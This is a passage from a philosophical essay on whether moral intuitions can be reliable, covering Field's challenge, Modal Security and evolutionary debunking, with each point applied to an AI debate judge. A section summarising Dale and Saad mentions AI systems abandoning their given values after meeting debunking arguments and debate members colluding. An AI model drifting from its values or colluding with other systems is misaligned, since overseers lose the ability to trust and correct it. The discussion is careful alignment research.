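Clarke-Doane observes that Field's challenge arises wherever truths are independent of human minds, not only where they concern peculiar objects such as numbers. It therefore carries over to ethics even if wrongness is a property and not an object. Schechter states the moral version in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*. Robust realists usually hold that our considered moral beliefs are mostly true, or at least do much better than chance. That would be a striking fact, and having to leave such a fact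 unexplained counts against a theory. Schechter adds that other considerations could outweigh this drawback.

For debate, the pattern to explain is that, for most moral claims p,

if p wins before this judge, then p.

Debaters can expose factual mistakes and bad inferences, which explains part of the pattern, much as proofs do in mathematics. That leaves the moral leaf judgements:

if the judge accepts p as a basic moral claim after hearing the other side, then p.

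If Alice wins because the judge thinks distance is morally irrelevant in itself, the realist has to explain how the judge's belief is connected to the moral fact. The judge doesn't have to be right every time for the verdict to be evidence. A likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 would be enough, but the realist would still have to explain why the ratio is above 1.

When beliefs match facts, there seem to be four possible explanations:

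- The facts shape the beliefs. People believe it is raining because the rain is making them wet.
- The beliefs shape the facts. A banknote has value because people believe that others will accept it.
- Something else shapes both. Schechter mentions someone who sees a pot of water on a stove and knows that it will boil. The future boiling can't have caused the belief, but the stove is responsible for both.
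- The match is luck. Someone glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right.

Causal inertness rules out moral facts shaping our beliefs. Mind-independence rules out our beliefs shaping the moral facts, or at least the basic ones.

Neither thesis rules out a third factor that shapes both our moral beliefs and the moral facts, but this factor could hardly be a common cause. If distance is morally irrelevant, it is necessarily irrelevant, and no event made it so. The third factor would have to cause our beliefs but determine the moral facts in some non-causal way. Schechter considers such third-factor accounts the most plausible direct reply to the challenge.

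The judge's intuitions might also be right by luck. But a realist who thinks that only luck could have made them right has no reason to expect that they are.

Schechter thinks the reliability challenge doesn't need to appeal to evolution. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have made the problem vivid by describing how natural selection shaped our moral beliefs, but it would arise for any origin in which moral facts played no part. Baras (2017) reports in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* that some philosophers consider the Benacerraf–Field argument the strongest challenge to realism about non-causal truths. As the title suggests, Baras thinks realists can answer it.

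### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) raises a different problem. In his example, you turn a corner and see some young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work out that this is wrong, because you can see it. Harman asks whether you react this way because the act is wrong, or only because of a moral sense that your upbringing may have given you.

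Harman contrasts this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone past. The best explanation of the physicist's belief includes the proton, because it made the trail that the physicist saw. The best explanation of your moral belief about the cat seems to include only the fire, the cat and your psychology. We believe in protons because they help to explain what we observe, so if moral facts explain no observations, perhaps we have no good reason to believe in them.

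Harman's challenge is about whether there are any moral facts. The reliability challenge is to explain why our beliefs match the moral facts, assuming there are some. An answer to one may not answer the other. As Schechter describes it, Enoch's reply to Harman is that a person who seriously deliberates about what to do has to assume that there is an answer, and that this justifies belief in normative truths just as usefulness in explanation would. If Enoch is right, a judge who deliberates about distance can assume that there is an answer, but it doesn't follow that the judge's intuition is any guide to it. Conversely, even if a third thing explained why our intuitions match the moral facts, those facts still wouldn't explain any observations, and Harman could still ask why we should believe in them.

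### Clarke-Doane's reply

Because Field grants that our beliefs are true, the challenge can't work by giving evidence that they are false. It has to be an undercutting defeater, meaning information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, defend a condition on all such defeaters. According to this condition, which gives their paper its title, evidence undercuts a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They define both terms relative to the method by which we formed the belief:

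- A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, we would not have held it by that method.
- A belief is safe if that method could not easily have given us a false belief about the same question or a similar enough one.

Suppose you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a certain claim or its opposite. You should stop trusting your belief about that claim. This is consistent with Modal Security, because you could easily have believed the opposite. Or suppose you learn that you tend to overrate yourself. You would probably have thought you were a good driver even if you weren't, so that belief is not sensitive.

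Clarke-Doane argues that the reliability challenge gives us no comparable reason to doubt our moral beliefs. For example, suppose that distance is necessarily morally irrelevant. The judge's belief that it is irrelevant is sensitive if the judge would not have held it had distance mattered. But distance could not have mattered, and on the standard theory, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Every belief in a necessary truth is therefore sensitive, whatever its source. If you tossed a coin to decide whether a forty-digit number was prime, and the coin happened to be right, your belief would be sensitive.

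So this defence is correct on the standard theory but does not count in the judge's favour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* criticises the sensitivity condition for shedding no light on mathematical or logical knowledge.

One could insist that it makes sense to ask what the judge would have believed if, impossibly, distance had mattered. Presumably the judge would have believed the same thing. Clarke-Doane answers that many beliefs nobody wants to give up also fail this test. For example, we believe that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a car. Some metaphysicians deny this, and if they had been right, we would still have believed in cars. If this insensitivity undermined our moral beliefs, it would seem to undermine our belief in cars too.

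Moral beliefs about particular cases are easier to defend. Take the belief that a passer-by did wrong by leaving a child in a pond. If the passer-by had not done wrong, the most likely reason is that the child was only playing or that someone else had already waded in. A judge who knew the facts would then have judged differently. This argument works only if the judge's basic principles are right.

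A true moral belief is unsafe if it could easily have been false or if we could easily have believed its opposite. If basic moral truths are necessary, they could not have been false, so the safety of our beliefs in them depends on how easily our intuitions could have differed. Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made some of these intuitions inevitable, such as the intuition that killing our offspring is bad. Evolutionary critics of realism often say that our ancestors would have benefited from such beliefs whether or not they were true. If so, we could not easily have had different ones, and the critics have helped to show that our core moral beliefs are safe.

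However, this shows only that the beliefs are safe *if they are true*. Clarke-Doane also makes the point with objective probabilities, meaning probabilities that don't depend on what anyone knows. Let p be a basic moral claim that we were almost bound to believe. If p is true, it is necessarily true, so

Pr(p) = 1, Pr(we believe p) ≈ 1, and hence Pr(p and we believe p) ≈ 1.

But if p is false, it is necessarily false. Then Pr(p) = 0, so the probability that we believe p and are right is also 0. Someone who is 50% confident of p should give each of the two calculations a 50% chance of applying.

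Field lets the realist assume that p is true, but a person who consults a debate to find out whether distance matters morally cannot assume the answer. Suppose the judge was bound to find distance irrelevant. The judge would then almost certainly reach that verdict whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The judge's belief may be safe, but the verdict is not evidence unless whatever bound the judge to the belief is connected with the moral truth. Modal Security is a principle about when to give up a justified belief we already hold, so even if it is correct, it doesn't settle when to adopt a new belief because of a verdict.

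### Objections to Modal Security

Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss several possible counterexamples. In one, Jan uses a trusted computer to find out which numbers are prime, and then learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten answers. Those ten numbers are in fact prime. They could not have been composite, and a stuck machine could not easily have given another answer, yet Jan should clearly stop relying on it. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that Jan could easily have typed in a composite number, which the machine would also have called prime. Because safety covers similar questions, Jan's beliefs are unsafe after all.

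This reply is not available in a more extreme case. In every possible world, Aya asks the same computer the same questions and gets the same true answers. Aya then learns that the answers come from a random number generator. Some philosophers think this discovery undermines Aya's beliefs, even though neither the answers nor the truths could have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras doubt that the case makes sense, since it is hard to see how a random generator could give the same answers in every possible world. They add that Aya's method may be to trust random number generators about mathematics, which is generally unsafe.

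But there is no agreed way to decide which method someone is using. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that there will always be one description of how we form moral beliefs under which they count as unsafe, and another under which they count as safe if they are true. This makes the principle hard to apply to a debate judge, who could be consulting a moral intuition, consulting an intuition about strangers in need, and agreeing with their parents, all at the same time.

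Schechter objects that Modal Security makes some beliefs too easy to defend. If people take a belief to be necessarily true and find it hard to avoid, the principle would let them easily answer every argument against it, including good ones. Schechter also thinks the reliability challenge might satisfy the principle. If nothing could explain why we are reliable, that is some reason to suspect that we aren't, and so to doubt that our beliefs are safe.

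Korman and Locke (2023) raise a related objection in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*. Perhaps a defeater only has to leave us without justification for thinking that our belief is safe. We inferred that it was safe from the premises that the moral claim is necessarily true and that we could not easily have believed otherwise. The first premise is itself a moral belief, so, in Korman and Locke's words, "defeat trickles up". If the missing explanation undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines this premise, and the argument for safety fails.

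Alternatively, a defeater might have to give us positive reason to think our belief is *not* safe. This would protect moral beliefs, but it would also protect beliefs that people ought to give up. For example, Wanda believes that worms are insects because Abe said so, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. Cas, whom Wanda has every reason to trust, then tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda has learned nothing bad about Abe, who may be an excellent source, but she should still stop believing him about worms. Clarke-Doane and Baras gave a similar example and complicated their principle to handle it. Korman and Locke argue that the new version again fails to block the challenge to moral beliefs.

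This objection seems right. It shows that a realist can't dismiss the challenge by citing Modal Security, though it doesn't show that the challenge succeeds. Clarke-Doane can still fairly ask why a missing explanation should matter if it gives no sign that our beliefs are unsafe or insensitive. It matters to someone relying on a verdict because they need a reason to think that the verdict is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. An explanation would provide that reason, and ethics has no uncontested test results that could provide it instead.

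### What safety would mean for a verdict

We can call a verdict safe if the procedure that produced it could not easily have produced a false verdict on the same or a similar question. The procedure includes the rules, the debaters and the way of choosing a judge. If a "yes" about distance is necessarily true, it is unsafe on that question only if the debate could easily have ended in "no", perhaps because of a different judge, a different order of speeches or a cleverer Bob.

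The judge's answers to similar questions also matter. Suppose the judge would deny that distance, kinship, nationality or a past promise ever makes a moral difference in itself. If promises do make a difference, the judge's "yes" about distance may be true in the same way as the stuck computer's "prime".

People can partly test this by repeating the debate. Suppose 100 judges from the same pool hear Alice and Bob, and 70 say "yes" and 30 say "no". Whatever the truth about distance, at least 30 of those verdicts are wrong, so the procedure is unsafe on this question. If all 100 judges say "yes", they are either all right or all wrong, so their agreement can't show by itself that the procedure is reliable.

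The argument that evolution made our intuitions inevitable is also weakest where debates would be most useful. It works better for intuitions that few people need to debate, such as that it is wrong to kill one's children. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that cultural selection has produced divergent moral systems that all help societies to function. If attitudes to distant strangers are among the things that diverged, a judge could easily have grown up with the opposite intuition.

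### How far the comparison with mathematics goes

Schechter points out that mathematics and logic face versions of the same challenge. It is implausible that we should give up realism about all these subjects, so the challenge presumably has some answer. But the answer for mathematics might rely on things that ethics lacks.

Mathematicians agree much more than moral philosophers do. They can usually settle whether a disputed proof works, while people who accept that Singer's conclusion follows from his premises still disagree about the premises. Mathematicians' agreement doesn't answer Field's question of why the axioms they accept are true. But moral disagreement makes the realist's task harder, because if two careful judges have opposite intuitions about whether distance matters morally, one of them is wrong, and an explanation of why moral intuitions are reliable has to allow for that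 error.

Mathematics has open questions of this kind too. The standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and Clarke-Doane reports that realists typically neither accept nor reject it. A moral realist could likewise suspend judgement about whether distance matters morally, but would still have to decide whether to send the money.

Science also depends on mathematics. Clarke-Doane quotes Mark Steiner's argument that any theory that explains what causes our belief in arithmetic will itself contain arithmetic. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong goes further and suggests that people evolved to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because those who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would have died. Someone with the false belief who watched two wolves and then three more enter a cave, and later saw four leave, would have thought the cave was empty. One can reply that the fifth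 wolf, not the number, explains the death. Field objects that science uses only a small part of mathematics, and Clarke-Doane replies that the part it uses might support the rest. This debate is unresolved, but there is no equally strong argument for ethics. No science uses the premise that distance is morally irrelevant, and the explanation of how a judge came to believe it could be the same even if it were false.

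Mathematical realists can also appeal to plenitude, the view that every consistent mathematical theory describes something. Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology* (1995), proposed that all the mathematical objects that could possibly exist do exist. Any consistent theory is then true of some of these objects, so mathematicians only need to be consistent. The continuum hypothesis, for example, would be true of some sets and false of others. Field accepts that this kind of view makes mathematical knowledge intelligible, and Clarke-Doane, in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem*, describes the version for sets as increasingly influential.

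Schechter imagines the equivalent in ethics, a society that believes causing gratuitous suffering is wrong except on Tuesdays. On the plenitude view, its word for "wrong" refers to a slightly different property from ours, and what its members say about that property is true. Neither inertness nor mind-independence rules this out, so Schechter lists the denial of plenitude as a separate part of robust realism. Plenitude would make verdicts reliable very easily, but someone with £10 would still not know whether to give it or keep it. A judge with coherent moral views would be right to favour Alice, and a judge with different coherent views would be right to favour Bob, each in their own sense of "wrong".

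Computer-checked proofs show another difference. In the language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but the check doesn't settle whether those axioms are true, so Field's question about them remains. This rarely troubles mathematicians, because most accept the axioms.

Someone could write Singer's argument in Lean too, and the computer could confirm that a duty to give follows from his principle and the facts about famine relief. It could also confirm that Bob's conclusion follows from the principle that we owe more to people nearby. Ethics has no agreed axioms to decide between the two principles, so the judge would still have to choose by intuition.

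## Evolutionary debunking of the judge's moral intuitions

When a judge has to choose between two moral principles by intuition, the intuition's origin seems relevant. The reliability challenge assumes only that moral facts did not produce it. Evolutionary debunkers also argue that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs independently of moral truth, and that these beliefs therefore lose their justification.

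An evolutionary debunking argument needs a causal premise about how we came to hold our moral beliefs and an epistemic premise about why beliefs with that history deserve less trust. One can accept either premise and reject the other.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the best-known evolutionary debunking argument. It argues against any view on which some truths about value are mind-independent, including robust moral realism.

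Street's causal premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to come closer, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. We should therefore expect selection to have favoured some values over others, and people's actual values fit this expectation. In very different cultures, people tend to think they should repay good treatment and owe more to their own children than to strangers. Hardly anyone thinks we owe strangers more or that altruists deserve punishment. Street also notes that chimpanzees seem to treat a favour, such as grooming or shared food, as calling for one in return.

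Street thinks selection worked on tendencies more basic than particular moral judgements. These are tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, as when a bird feels a pull to feed its chicks. They then influenced our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered morality would probably have differed in loosely corresponding ways. The premise doesn't require genes for particular judgements, and whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing.

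Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our value judgements is related to the independent truths about value. If they say there is no relation, our judgements could match those truths only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Because the range of values that creatures could conceivably have is huge, most of our value judgements would then probably be false, which few realists are willing to accept.

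A realist might reply that people also reflect on their values, and that reflection can correct the distortions selection introduced. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the non-moral facts. If selection distorted most of our value judgements, then most of the judgements we would use to correct them are distorted too.

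A debate sorts the judge's intuitions in the same way. Alice tests the judge's view about distance by asking about someone who can save a far-off child by pressing a button, and the judge answers with another intuition. If Street is right, the debate can make the judge more consistent without bringing the judge closer to the moral truth. Some realists think that reason is no longer bound by its evolutionary origins, but McKay (2023) denies this in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*

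Realists could instead say there *is* a relation, most obviously that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested that we were selected for our ability to respond to reasons, just as giraffes were selected for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. Its main rival is the adaptive link account, on which value judgements helped our ancestors because they linked circumstances to useful behaviour. A Venus flytrap snaps shut when an insect lands on it, and similarly, a person who judges that they should return a favour does so. Both responses can be useful even if there are no truths about value.

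Street thinks the adaptive link account is better science:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. We can see why it helped to notice a fire or a predator, but nobody ever fell over an irreducibly normative truth or got eaten by one.
- It explains more. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders. This probably directed help to relatives and to those likely to return it. The tracking account would explain the tendency by saying that outsiders really do deserve worse treatment, which many people now reject.

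Some philosophers still defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, considers the three main objections to it flawed. But the account doesn't suit a realist who thinks that moral facts cause nothing, since the wrongness of an act could then never have helped or harmed anyone's ancestors. Such a realist needs some other relation between our evolved moral beliefs and the moral facts. Street argues that there isn't one, but realists who offer third-factor explanations disagree.

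### Darwin's hive bees

Charles Darwin speculated in *The Descent of Man* that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". The philosopher Michael Ruse has used similar examples to argue that if morality is independent of us, we might have evolved to miss it completely, believing that we should love our neighbours when we really ought to hate them.

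Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, points out that Ruse's argument, unlike Street's, requires that evolution could have given us different values. On Street's argument, even if selection was bound to give us the values we have, realists would still have to explain why these match the independent moral truths.

The biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts that moral bees are possible. A capacity for moral judgement may evolve only in animals with long childhoods, prolonged parental care and lasting pair bonds, and such animals would probably share many of our values. Realists could use this to weaken Ruse's debunking argument, but as Hopster observes, it would also support the causal premise of Street's, because evolution would then have strongly influenced what we value. If our values could have varied only a little, they may also be safe in the sense of Modal Security,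 but that would not make a judge's verdict evidence of moral truth.

### Joyce's pill

A belief's disreputable origin does not always discredit it, but Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that it sometimes does. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. Joyce thinks you should now doubt the belief. Although it is true, the discovery is an undercutting defeater for it. Joyce believes that we have an innate moral capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, and that learning this should likewise make us doubt our moral beliefs.

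Nearly everyone agrees that the belief in the pill case is discredited, but it is less clear which feature of the case discredits it, and therefore whether evolution has that feature too.

One suggestion is that the battle played no part in producing your belief. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, take evolutionary debunkers to be making this sort of point about moral facts. They criticise realists who think they can answer it without claiming that moral facts explain moral beliefs or that moral beliefs explain moral facts. A simple version of the rule behind this criticism says that we must give up every belief that we think neither explains nor is explained by the fact it is about. That is too strong, since we would then have to give up the belief that a pot of water on a hot stove will boil. Korman and Locke reject the simple rule and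 propose a more careful one. According to *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, the careful rule has a narrow reading that is implausible and a wide reading that realists can satisfy.

As with the reliability challenge, a debunking argument that uses any rule of this kind depends surprisingly little on evolution. Street accepts that one could construct a similar dilemma from any other causal influence on our values. Baras (2020) likewise argues in *No need to get up from the armchair* that debunkers who appeal to insensitivity can largely do without empirical research.

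A different suggestion is that once you know about the pill, you have no independent grounds for trusting your belief. This is too demanding if it means that we may trust a source only after independently confirming its reliability, because nobody can check the senses as a whole without using them. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, credits Katia Vavova with distinguishing this demand from a weaker one, that we should stop trusting a source if the independent evidence suggests it is unreliable.

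Vavova thinks this weaker principle can't support a debunking argument against all of morality. To discover that selection made our moral beliefs unreliable, we would have to compare the beliefs it favoured with the true ones. If we may assume some moral truths, such as that pain is bad, the beliefs selection favoured seem to overlap quite a lot with the true ones. Without any such assumptions, we have nothing to compare our beliefs with, and so no evidence that they are unreliable.

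### Evidence about our own judgement

Koon's answer relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we can judge something. Suppose a colleague has put a drug in your coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home you see three geese in a field. You have to set aside what you seem to see and ask how reliable a person in your position would be, because seeing the geese can't show that you aren't hallucinating them.

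Another of Koon's examples is meant to show that we can learn that we are bad at judging a subject without knowing anything about it. A physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete knows nothing about. Pete then finds out that the manufacturer designed the box as a metronome and discarded it because it didn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he still doesn't know what a morphic resonance field is. So Vavova seems to be wrong that we always need assumptions about a subject to learn that we are bad at judging it.

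Koon thinks selection favoured our moral intuitions because they helped our ancestors cooperate, and that things shaped for one task are usually useless for most others. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. A realist may object that morality and cooperation are much more closely related than arithmetic and pumping blood. Koon replies that we think so only because cooperation *seems* right to us, which relies on the same moral intuitions whose reliability is in question.

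This reply depends on the rule that we must set aside the intuitions in question. Koon calls that rule the least secure part of the argument, and some epistemologists, such as Thomas Kelly, would weigh all the evidence together. But the rule is easier to defend when someone is deciding whether to rely on a debate. That person wants to know whether the judge's intuitions track moral truth, and consulting those same intuitions is a poor way to find out. Consulting their own is not much better, since their intuitions have the same origins as the judge's.

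### The comparison with roulette

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, adds that the evolution of our moral instincts was a matter of chance, like a spin of a roulette wheel, where small changes at the start can make a large difference to where the ball lands. Koon gives the example of chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6% of their genes. Chimpanzees are violent and males dominate their groups, while bonobos are much more peaceful and coalitions of females are in charge. The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks the two species diverged because gorillas competed with the ancestors of chimpanzees for food on the north bank of the Congo River but did not live on the south bank. If a few thousand gorillas could make that much difference, our own moral instincts could easily have been different too.

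We can see why this is worrying without knowing anything about morality. Suppose a wheel has ten pockets, each standing for a different moral code, and no two of the codes can both be mostly true. At most one code is mostly true, so a fair spin has at most a 10% chance of landing on a mostly true code. Vavova objects that we can call a process random with respect to a subject only if we know something about the subject. Here, knowing that the codes are inconsistent with each other seems to be enough.

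But the argument also works only if the wheel is reasonably fair. If 95% of spins land in the same pocket, the argument doesn't rule out that the method is right 95% of the time. Koon concedes that evolution was biased in this way towards a few instincts, such as that one's own pain is bad and that one's children deserve care, since selection would have favoured these in almost any ape. The comparison with a wheel works better for attitudes towards strangers and other groups.

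If creatures like us were equally likely to end up with the intuition that distance is morally irrelevant whether or not it is, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the intuition gives a debate judge no evidence, however strongly evolution favored it. The debunker therefore needs to show mainly that the process that produced our intuitions was insensitive to moral truth, rather than that it favored some intuitions over others. Ruse makes this claim when he writes that we would have our moral beliefs "irrespective of whether or not a 'true' right and wrong existed". It is plausible if moral facts are inert, but a successful third-factor explanation would raise the ratio above 1.

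### Moral judgements without an evolutionary explanation

The causal premise is also open to doubt. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Arnon Levy and Yair Levy question whether natural selection produced morality in the way Street and Joyce assume. Hopster considers judgements that seem especially hard to explain by natural selection, such as that all human beings deserve respectful treatment whatever their group, or that animals matter morally. These judgements became widespread only recently, and it isn't obvious that people who accept them leave more descendants. The judgement that distance is morally irrelevant seems to be another example.

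Realists can explain different moral judgements in different ways. They can say that people arrived at the more inclusive judgements by reflecting on moral truths, while natural selection gave us some true beliefs, perhaps including the belief that pain is generally bad, and some false ones, such as those based on racial bias. Each kind of judgement then has to be assessed separately.

Hopster thinks debunkers can respond by turning from evolution to history. Darwin suggested that as small tribes united into larger communities, people extended their sympathies to everyone in the same nation, after which only "an artificial barrier" kept them from including all nations. A fuller history could add social learning, new factual knowledge and a norm of impartiality that may itself have an evolutionary explanation. If the best account of this kind doesn't include people grasping independent moral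 truths, it supports debunking in the same way as Street's adaptive link account. Hopster adds that people took a very long time to extend their sympathies so far, which is surprising if they were grasping a truth. This seems fairly weak evidence, because people also took a long time to discover atoms.

FitzPatrick makes a more basic objection in *Scientific Naturalism and the Explanation of Moral Beliefs*. Science can show that evolution and culture influence moral beliefs, but it hasn't shown that nothing else does. Someone who believes that human trafficking is wrong may believe it because they grasped good reasons. Debunkers who rule this out assume what they need to prove.

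Hopster aims the historical argument at realists who say that grasping moral truths helped to cause our beliefs. A realist who thinks moral truths have no causal effects doesn't make that claim, so it's no loss to this realist if historians can explain our beliefs without those truths. But this realist also gains little by showing that an intuition came from history rather than natural selection. If the abolition of slavery, cheap travel and television made people feel that distance is morally irrelevant, we still need some reason to think they would have been less likely to feel this if distance did matter morally.

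### Debunking some intuitions and not others

Street and Joyce aim their arguments at morality as a whole. Others argue that only some moral beliefs have a suspect origin. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Isaac Wiegman (2017) tries to debunk beliefs about retribution, and François Jaquet (2022) traces the belief that humans matter more than other animals to tribalism.

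A local argument of this kind avoids Vavova's objection, because it can take other moral beliefs for granted. If we already think that group membership makes no moral difference in itself, and learn that people favour their own group because this once helped them survive, we have a good explanation of the error. A local argument is also easier to accept than a global one, since we can give up a belief in retribution and keep the rest of morality. But it requires a reason to trust the moral beliefs we keep. A global argument, if it succeeds, leaves us with no moral beliefs we can trust.

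Alice could use a local argument about the drowning child and the distant stranger. She could say that our ancestors could almost never help people far away, and that anyone they did help nearby was likely to be a relative or to return the favour. So selection gave us a strong urge to help a child we can see and little concern for one we can't. This story is plausible but would need its own evidence. If it is true, the judge would feel that distance matters whether or not it does, and Alice can ask the judge to disregard that feeling.

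Bob can answer that the same evolutionary story explains why we feel so strongly about the child in the pond. Alice needs that feeling to convince the judge that we ought to help the stranger. Without it, letting the stranger die could be as wrong as letting the child drown only because neither is wrong. Her answer would still be "yes", but it would no longer give anyone a reason to send money.

The intuition that distance is irrelevant might survive where the opposing one doesn't. It is harder to explain by natural selection, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that we owe it to reason. But the lack of a debunking explanation is not yet a reason to trust it. Suppose that the judge starts at 50%, that the impartial intuition makes the irrelevance of distance three times more likely, and that the contrary intuition makes it three times less likely. If the two are independent pieces of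 evidence, debunking has these effects:

| Intuitions that still count as evidence | Probability that distance is irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Both | 50% |
| Only the impartial one | 75% |
| Only the contrary one | 25% |
| Neither | 50% |

Debunking supports Alice only if it removes the contrary intuition and leaves the impartial one in place. If it removes both, the judge is back at the starting point. A realist who thinks moral facts are inert has to explain why the impartial intuition should keep its ratio of 3, and so far we have no such explanation.

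### Dale and Saad on debunking and AI alignment

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what debunking arguments mean for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They think these arguments could matter even if unsound, because the arguments could change how confident we should be in our values, or change an AI system's values. They describe three kinds of problem.

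The most basic problem is that we might not know which values to choose. If evolution has led all our values astray, aligning an AI system with them is a mistake. We could tell the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, but choosing this instruction is also a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too. Dale and Saad regard arguments this sweeping as the least plausible, since rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs.

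Even if we know roughly what AI systems should aim for, debunking arguments may constrain that aim. Suppose we want the systems to do what people prefer. People may prefer that the systems consider evidence about the origins of people's own values. If some preferences depend on a debunked belief about outsiders, we may also have to decide whether those preferences should count.

Debunking arguments could also make alignment fail. A system that never encountered them in training might change its values when it encounters them in use. A system trained to accept all of them would quickly abandon the values it was given. A system trained to accept only good ones might still apply them too broadly. For example, after learning to reject bias against other species because it stems from tribalism, it might also stop caring about friends and family.

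Dale and Saad then consider four training methods:

| Method | What the AI system learns from | Why debunking is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Examples of human behaviour | Experts disagree about debunking, so there is no agreed behaviour to copy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The values it infers from human behaviour | The same lack of agreed examples, and no clear test of how the system applies them to new arguments |
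| Human feedback | People's ratings of its actions | People without special training are poor judges of debunking arguments |
| Iterated amplification | Copies of itself that each solve part of a problem | Nobody knows how to divide these arguments into parts that one can judge separately |

They conclude that none of these methods is promising on its own. They would add a mechanism for correction, such as training the system to ask for human approval before any high-stakes action. They also think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because people may be able to correct it later if it wrongly ignores a debunking argument, whereas wrongly accepting one could be catastrophic.

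### Debunking arguments in a debate

Dale and Saad mention debate as an option within an "AI parliament", a group of AI systems with different outlooks that acts only when most or all of them agree. They worry that letting the members debate could encourage groupthink or collusion. They do not assess debate as a training method, but their comments on the other methods suggest where it would help and where it wouldn't.

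Debate has an advantage over ordinary human feedback because an opposing debater can help the judge evaluate a debunking argument. If Alice claims that our ancestors had no dealings with distant strangers, Bob can produce evidence of long-distance trade. If she infers from a belief's usefulness that it is false, he can point out the fallacy. Debate is well suited to questions like these, which cover much of the causal premise.

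The epistemic premise is more like the case of amplification. Dale and Saad expect that AI systems could check whether a debunking argument is valid, but think the argument is hard to assess because it is entangled with many other philosophical questions. A debate has to end in a leaf judgement, and here the judge might have to decide whether an intuition selected for cooperation can also be a guide to moral truth. That is a large question, and the judge is no better placed to settle it than whether distance matters morally.

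Debaters also have an incentive to debunk selectively. Alice will debunk the judge's attachment to people nearby, and Bob will debunk the judge's horror at the pond. Both can do this whether or not distance matters morally, because the evolutionary facts are the same either way. Who succeeds depends partly on the evidence about evolution and partly on which intuition the judge is more willing to give up, and that willingness has the same origins as the intuitions. A judge could insist that each debater apply the same test to the intuitions on their own side. This would prevent some tricks, but it might leave the judge with no basis for a verdict.

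Bob might also say that Alice's argument undermines itself, because our sense of what counts as good evidence evolved too. Koon replies that this wouldn't restore the beliefs under attack. Suppose Eric learns that a drug has distorted all his reasoning about what he ought to do or believe. He can no longer trust the principle that tells him to doubt his recent moral conclusions, but it would be absurd for him to regain confidence in them. He should suspend judgement about the whole matter. But a debate judge has to pick a winner. If the judge has suspended judgement about distance, the verdict will depend on something else, such as which debater sounded more sensible.

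The debate rules could allow a debater to answer "nobody can know". But global debunking arguments apply equally to every moral question, so a judge who found them convincing once would probably find them convincing every time. The trained system would then always give that answer, even when asked whether it is wrong to torture children for fun. If judges never found these arguments convincing, the system would learn not to give that answer, even if it was correct.

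Self-play reduces one of the risks that Dale and Saad describe. Debaters who are trying to win will come across debunking arguments during training if those arguments work, so the system is less likely to encounter them for the first time later. But the debaters learn only which of these arguments persuade a judge. An AI judge that learned its moral views from human writing or human ratings would not give us an independent check, because it would have inherited our views.

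One could follow Dale and Saad's advice about caution and refuse to act on a verdict that depends on debunking unless many different judges agree. This protects people from a clever argument for something terrible, but it also preserves whatever errors evolution left us with. If distance really is morally irrelevant, this caution leaves distant strangers worse off.

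## Third-factor explanations of why intuitions might be reliable

Even if moral facts have no effects, something may explain them. A beating is wrong at least partly because it hurts, and the pain also affects what bystanders believe. Lutz describes this as an indirect connection between moral facts and moral beliefs. The natural facts that determine the moral facts also help cause the beliefs, so the two can match even though neither produces the other.

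A third-factor explanation makes two claims about some factor F:

- F makes certain moral claims true.
- F explains, usually through natural selection, why people believe those claims.

If both claims are correct, the beliefs are not true by accident. The first claim is a moral premise, and each account needs its own. The second is for biologists and psychologists to assess.

### Enoch on survival

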